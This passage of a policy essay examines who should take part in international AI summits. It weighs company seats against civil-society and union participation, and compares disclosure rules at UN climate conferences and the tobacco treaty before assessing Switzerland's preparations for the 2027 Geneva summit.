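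Critics reply that oil companies once had inside knowledge too, and hid it. In 1980, the American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil industry association, published a booklet that was optimistic about continued growth in fossil fuels and played down the climate risks. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Stanford University engineer John Laurmann had warned the institute's own secret task force six months earlier that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". ExxonMobil also made public statements that contradicted its internal findings.

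The report concludes that independent assessment of the risks could have rewarded the more responsible energy companies and protected consumers. On this view, a company's private knowledge is a good reason to require disclosure rather than let its executives choose what to share on stage.

The oil industry example may understate the problem with AI. Academic researchers were already reporting much of what the oil companies knew internally, so governments could have acted without the companies' files. But an outside researcher can't check a developer's claims about an AI model by rebuilding it if the model costs a billion dollars to train.

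## Arguments over company seats and rules for participation

Governments depend on what companies know about AI. Supporters of a large company presence at the AI summits see this as a reason to give companies seats, while opponents see it as a reason for caution. Most of the proposed rules are meant to let governments use the companies' knowledge without giving companies control over what the summits decide.

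### Knowledge, control and quick promises

The simplest argument for inviting companies is that they know things other participants don't. According to *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, current arrangements wrongly assume that regulators can see what is happening in frontier AI development. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, has made a similar case to the UN. It wanted the UN's dialogue on AI to draw on private-sector work so that discussions would be "grounded in real-world implementation experience" (CCIA 2026).

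Companies would also have to carry out much of what a summit might agree. If governments want a model tested before release or shut down in an emergency, company engineers will have to help run the tests and build the shutdown mechanism. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, similarly says it works with technology companies because they "provide and control the digital infrastructure" (quoted in McNeil). This is an awkward argument for giving companies a seat, because letting a company shape the rules becomes more dangerous as its control grows.

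Executives can make promises on the spot, but a minister usually needs approval from colleagues or a parliament. In late September 2026, Donald Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to Washington, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. They could agree quickly partly because everyone else was left out. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that the arrangement involved no legislative choice, transparent process or public vote.

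Velasco and colleagues also argue that the summits have strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies, presumably because a public deadline gives those teams something to hold their bosses to. They don't give an example, and the two authors from Google DeepMind might be biased on this point or might have seen it for themselves.

Companies may also be less hostile to rules than their critics assume. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026) surveyed 32 private-sector actors. The most common view was that stronger mandatory accountability would improve results for both the respondents' own organisations and the public. This is weak evidence, because the most common view may not have been a majority view. With three possible answers, 12 of the 32 respondents could have been enough. Companies that answer a survey about accountability are also probably friendlier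 to it than most, and *Tech at the Table* acknowledges that its sample can't represent the whole private sector.

### Small meetings and broad ones

Velasco and colleagues also considered how large a summit should be. A meeting open to every country has more legitimacy but may produce a weaker text, while a small one can agree on more but looks like a rich countries' club. Their solution is to split the summit into two tracks:

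- Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be countries that meet set criteria, such as having advanced AI capabilities or jurisdiction over the companies that build the models. The leading AI companies would join them, perhaps as observers.
- Track 2 would deal with AI in the public interest. The host and a steering committee of Track 1 members would invite a much wider range of countries, and the host would set the agenda.

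The suggested members of Track 1 are 15 countries and the EU. None of the countries is in Africa or Latin America. Switzerland is also not included, so it would not have been eligible to host the 2027 summit, since only Track 1 countries could bid.

The plan would give companies a regular place in Track 1, the more powerful track because Velasco and colleagues recommend putting the political effort behind declarations there. Civil society would have no comparable place in it. Velasco and colleagues call civil society's perspectives "essential" and point to the French working groups and affiliated events as a way to include them, but Paris already had those, and campaigners still complained that they had little effect.

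Small meetings have some support from Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, which helped organise the 2023 open letter against the Bletchley guest list. Writing in the Deccan Herald after the New Delhi summit, Tennison still called Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", but judged that it had come closest to getting concrete government commitments with real requirements for companies. It had also brought AI's advocates face to face with their critics. New Delhi admitted far more people, but Tennison thought its main day had no time for dialogue or dissent.

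### Conflicts of interest and public authority

The main objection to company seats is that companies have a financial stake in the rules under discussion. A developer that advises ministers on safety tests will know more than they do about which tests are useful, but it will also know which ones its next model would fail. It can take advantage of this without lying, by saying less about the tests its model would fail.

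Every participant has interests, including a host government that wants data centres. But a government, at least in a democracy, also has to answer to people whom a bad rule would hurt, while a company answers mainly to its owners. This is a good reason not to let companies decide, but a much weaker reason not to listen to them.

Opponents also dislike that summits present executives as the equals of heads of state. Hickok and colleagues thought the lasting image of New Delhi was of Narendra Modi holding hands with technology executives, all men and mostly from large American companies. The Paris Call put heads of state and AI leaders on the same list of signatories. A photograph can make it harder for an official to say no to one of those companies a month later, even though it doesn't change the declaration.

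The broadest objection is to multistakeholder forums in general. Burns summarises a report in which the Transnational Institute, a research and campaign organisation in Amsterdam, argued that over 20 years the UN has changed from a body of governments into one that brings corporations into global governance, to the exclusion of civil society and the Global South. Each state in a treaty negotiation has a recognised place and must carry out what it ratifies, whereas somebody has to choose the "stakeholders" in a multistakeholder forum, and those chosen may share in decisions without any public duty. Open invitations tend to favour those with the staff and money to attend every meeting.

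The argument that company participation displaces public authority applies poorly to the summit declarations, which only governments sign, and much better to the companies' own commitments. At Seoul, the companies promised to set limits on their own models, a task that a public authority might otherwise have taken on. Those promises displaced public authority only if governments would have regulated without them, and many governments showed little sign of wanting to.

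Austin uses American finance to show what a public authority adds to self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint safety body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they say is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, and no public authority oversees the new AI body. Companies could help write technical standards at a summit if a public authority oversaw the work, but the summits have no such authority.

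### Whether campaigners should attend

Some campaigners doubt that they should go to the summits at all. Before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh and colleagues asked, "Should we even engage?" They thought the fights most likely to restrain the AI industry were national or very local, such as disputes over data centres, and that summits might distract from these. A small rights group that sends its only policy expert abroad for a week can't use that person to challenge a planning application at home. Having a few campaigners on a panel also makes it easier for the host to call the event inclusive.

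The same paper also gives reasons to attend. Campaigners can cite the summits' themes in public arguments, and can push for words such as "democratisation" to mean a challenge to the largest companies. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore used the New Delhi summit to develop their own agenda while remaining sceptical of the official one. This seems a sensible compromise for a group with money, and the Dublin unions' counter-summit took a similar approach. But a group outside the summit can't comment on drafts, and governments are free to ignore the group.

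No one has measured whether groups achieve more by accepting a seat or by refusing one. The answer probably depends on what the seat includes, and a group could reasonably accept a place in the drafting consultations but refuse a ten-minute panel slot.

### Whom campaigners represent and who pays them

Companies can fairly ask whom the campaigners represent. Most rights groups have no large membership and hold no public elections. Trade unions have a better claim to represent people, since their members can usually vote for their leaders. The absence of unions from the Bletchley list is therefore harder to defend than the small number of charities on it. Groups from rich countries are also more likely to attend, as suggested by the mostly European signatories of the letter before the Paris summit.

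Funding raises a similar problem. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker on the Bletchley list, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had also invested in Anthropic. Google and Amazon sponsored the satellite event in New Delhi where civil society was the largest group. This doesn't mean the donors chose what anyone said, but campaigners who want companies to disclose their interests have little reason to object to disclosing their own grants.

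Campaigners' lack of a mandate is a stronger argument against giving them a vote than against hearing them. A group that has spent years helping people after an algorithm wrongly denied them benefits knows something useful, even if nobody elected it. The chief executives are also unelected, as Austin says of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

Some organisers have tried to involve the public more directly. At Bletchley, Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI, in which 11 members of the public followed events around the summit and made recommendations. Eleven people are too few to represent a country statistically, though they had the advantage of not being professional campaigners. The Global Network Initiative describes a larger scheme, the Citizens' Track, which would support hundreds of community assemblies and give them "docking points" in the UN dialogue and the Geneva AI summit.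 Its planners discussed funding the assemblies locally and from several sources so that no single donor could control them. They are still looking for partners, and the "docking points" will achieve little unless the host agrees to respond to what the assemblies submit.

### Equal numbers and equal influence

Companies would probably still have more influence than campaigners if a host gave both the same number of seats. They have the models, and they can offer a country investment or threaten to build elsewhere. They have also supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing AI. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) calls this "narrative power", meaning that a company's stories and standing make its way of describing AI seem natural, partly because governments have lost their own technical staff. Two more campaigners on a panel won't much affect an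 official who already thinks of AI policy as a race.

The summits also offer some evidence that a few civil society participants can be enough to have influence. Three civil society representatives sat at the table at Bletchley, and Tennison thought their influence was visible in the chair's summary of the discussions. This is one person's reading of the summary, without drafts to compare, but it is not the conclusion one might expect from the organiser of a protest letter. Many more campaigners took part in New Delhi, but Hickok and colleagues found that the campaigners' sessions had little connection to decisions.

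Adding speakers would not fix Hickok and colleagues' complaint that organisers invite groups to speak but not to set agendas. A host that wanted to give civil society more influence would do better to let five groups help choose the themes than to add 50 more to the programme. Counting the groups that attend is still somewhat useful, because a group with no seat can't take part, and attendance is easier to check than influence.

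### How the proposed rules would work

Publishing the guest list is the easiest reform, since the host already needs the names for badges. To be useful, the list would have to give each person's employer and delegation, including for people who attend with a government. Publishing a provisional list of organisations a month or two ahead would let missing groups object in time, and a final list afterwards would show who came. Security is a reason to withhold some names until the event is over, but hardly to withhold them permanently.

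Participants could also declare who employs them, who paid for their trip and who their main funders are. The World Health Organization (WHO) goes further by sorting outside organisations into NGOs, companies, foundations and academic institutions, under a framework it adopted in 2016. It also keeps a public register and can treat an NGO as a company if companies have enough influence over it. Under a similar rule, a start-up association that depended on the largest technology companies could be classed as industry.

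Reserved seats would guarantee each group a minimum. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends "explicit balance targets" for the UN dialogue, so that it reflects people whom AI governs as well as those who build it. A summit host would have to specify which parts of the event a target covers, because balance in the exhibition hall would not make up for its absence in the leaders' session. The host would also have to say who chooses the participants, because if it chooses the campaigners itself, it can pick friendly ones. One alternative is the system used at UN climate conferences, where observers belong to nine constituencies that coordinate their own speakers, including separate ones for business, environmental groups and trade unions.

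Travel support would help people who have a seat but can't afford to attend. If Switzerland paid CHF 4,000 each to bring 100 campaigners to Geneva, it would spend CHF 400,000, or about 7% of the estimated cost of the main event. The money would need to arrive early enough for people to apply for visas. CCG and GNI (2026), the organisers of the New Delhi satellite event, asked the UN for dedicated funds to build AI skills among governments and civic groups in poorer countries, which would help those groups prepare as well as attend. Hickok and colleagues agree that paying for flights isn't enough.

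A permanent secretariat could keep an accreditation list between summits, so groups wouldn't have to reapply to each host. Velasco and colleagues compared three versions: a small team under the host, a core team that stays on through several summits, and a fully independent office. They prefer the core team because an independent office would be expensive and require difficult negotiations. They also want the past, current and next hosts to work together, and each host to be chosen two years ahead. An independent office might resist powerful companies better, but whoever houses it could gain influence instead. The climate conferences show that a secretariat doesn't guarantee balanced participation either.

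Shared sessions, which Hickok and colleagues call "mingled tracks", would put ministers, executives and campaigners in the same working discussion. Their timing matters more than the seating plan, because they could change the declaration while governments are still drafting it but probably not on the last day. The host could also publish the draft, invite written comments and explain which ones it had accepted. CCIA and the Center on International Cooperation both support open written submissions to the UN dialogue, so industry isn't opposing this reform. However, companies have more staff to write submissions, so a host that simply counted submissions would make the imbalance worse.

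Tracking would make promises easier to check. Each commitment would need a deadline, a measure of success and an assessor other than the organisation that made it. The civil society tracker of the Seoul commitments shows that outsiders can already do some of this. CSIS judged the same promises more generously, so the measure has to be clear from the start. The three principles in the Center on International Cooperation's September paper are "independently assessable reporting", built-in accountability and participation based on defined roles. At a summit, a defined role could mean that a company gives evidence on testing methods but leaves before governments discuss penalties. A host could also refuse to invite companies that broke their last promises, though this might be hard for a host hoping for investment.

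### Disclosure at the UN climate conferences

The UN climate secretariat has already tried disclosure on a far larger scale. Since COP28 in 2023, it has required participants to state whom they represent. For COP30 in 2025, it also asked those outside government delegations to disclose who was funding their participation and confirm that their aims matched those of the climate convention.

The first rule exposed many fossil fuel lobbyists and the governments that had brought them. The publicity may also have changed some behaviour. The EU brought fewer lobbyists to COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, and Sabido attributes the fall to public pressure. But lobbyists' share of all participants rose for two years after COP28, so disclosure didn't drive them away.

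The newer questions about funding did not apply to people with government badges, who included nearly half of the known lobbyists at COP30. Many people in national delegations also gave a vague affiliation or none. A company that wants to avoid the questions can therefore ask a friendly ministry for a badge.

An AI summit could copy the form but require everyone to complete it, and deny a badge to anyone who leaves an answer blank. But governments would then have to apply this requirement to their own delegations, which is probably why the climate rules don't include it.

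### The tobacco treaty

The WHO's tobacco treaty takes a much harder line. It came into force in 2005 and has more than 180 parties. Under Article 5.3, they must protect their tobacco-control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. Guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 start from the principle that the industry's interests and public health are in fundamental conflict. They recommend that governments:

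- meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and do so openly
- refuse partnerships with them, and voluntary codes in place of laws
- keep industry employees off the bodies that set health policy and out of delegations to the treaty's meetings
- apply the same limits to tobacco companies that the state owns

Under the article, an official has to justify meeting a company, rather than justify refusing to meet. The article still allows some contact, since a health ministry has to tell a company what to print on a packet.

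The article has had legal force in some countries. In 2019, for example, Kenya's Supreme Court upheld tobacco regulations that included limits on contact between officials and the industry. But companies found ways around it. In 2017, Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Philip Morris International had run a secret campaign to weaken the treaty, which included private contact with delegates around the 2016 conference in India. In a campaigners' 2023 index of industry interference in 90 countries, more countries had worsened than improved.

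Smoking rates have fallen in much of the world since the treaty began, but higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws could explain this. Article 5.3 may have helped governments pass those laws. Isolating its effect would require comparing countries that applied it strictly with similar countries that applied it loosely, but countries that shut out tobacco companies probably differ in other ways too.

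The tobacco treaty's central principle doesn't transfer to AI. Governments want people to smoke less, but most want them to use AI more, and they need developers' help to test the models. The industry would also be hard to define, because banks, hospitals and airlines all use AI. Some of the treaty's rules would transfer more easily. A summit could keep AI company employees out of national delegations, disclose ministers' meetings with executives and refuse industry sponsorship. The rule against accepting voluntary codes in place of laws would be the most disruptive, because it would call into question the Seoul commitments, one of the summit series' best-known results.

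Switzerland is an unlikely country to adopt this model. It signed the tobacco treaty in 2004 but had not ratified it two decades later, and it ranked second from last in the 2023 index.

### What Switzerland has announced for Geneva

The Geneva summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre. In August 2026, the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the summit and recruit high-level participants. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists civil society among the participants, alongside governments, international organisations, academics and business.

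The government estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million and expects to have sponsors. It has promised that their money will not influence the strategic direction, the official agenda or the political outcomes. Outsiders could check this only if the organisers published each sponsor's name, its payment and what it received in return. The promise also doesn't clearly cover invitations or private meetings.

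Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads Switzerland's summit preparations, has described the aims differently to different audiences. At the UN dialogue in July, he called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" processes on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments that Switzerland chaired that year, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland also wants to use its summit to stress participation by developing countries. At a forum in Bern in September, Rösti said the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). These aims are compatible,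 but the investment aim is close to what France wanted from the Paris summit.

digitalswitzerland, which hosts that forum, is an umbrella organisation for digitalisation whose members include many companies. It is coordinating a national AI Action Plan with public, scientific and business groups, and expects the plan to be Switzerland's "central contribution", according to its *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*. In *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*, it also calls itself an official partner and says it plans a major side event. Whether a rights group or a trade union gets a similar role will be an early sign of how the Swiss understand "multi-stakeholder".

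Civil society does have some ways to participate. According to BAKOM, the pre-summit "Road to Geneva" consultations are open to it, and organisers of preparatory events can list them on the summit's website. The April roundtable was by invitation, but its organisers also held an open call for written contributions and sent the results to the government, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) advised Switzerland to run transparent working groups, include the Global South meaningfully, and aim for a few practical results with a credible follow-up system.

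Tennison thought Switzerland's experience of direct democracy could make it a champion of public participation, but warned that last-minute planning would ruin the chance. The Federal Council's August announcement and BAKOM's summit page do not mention selection criteria, reserved seats, a travel fund or a commitment to publish a guest list. The organisers could still publish a list in June at almost no cost, but a travel fund would have to open early in 2027 to help people who need visas.
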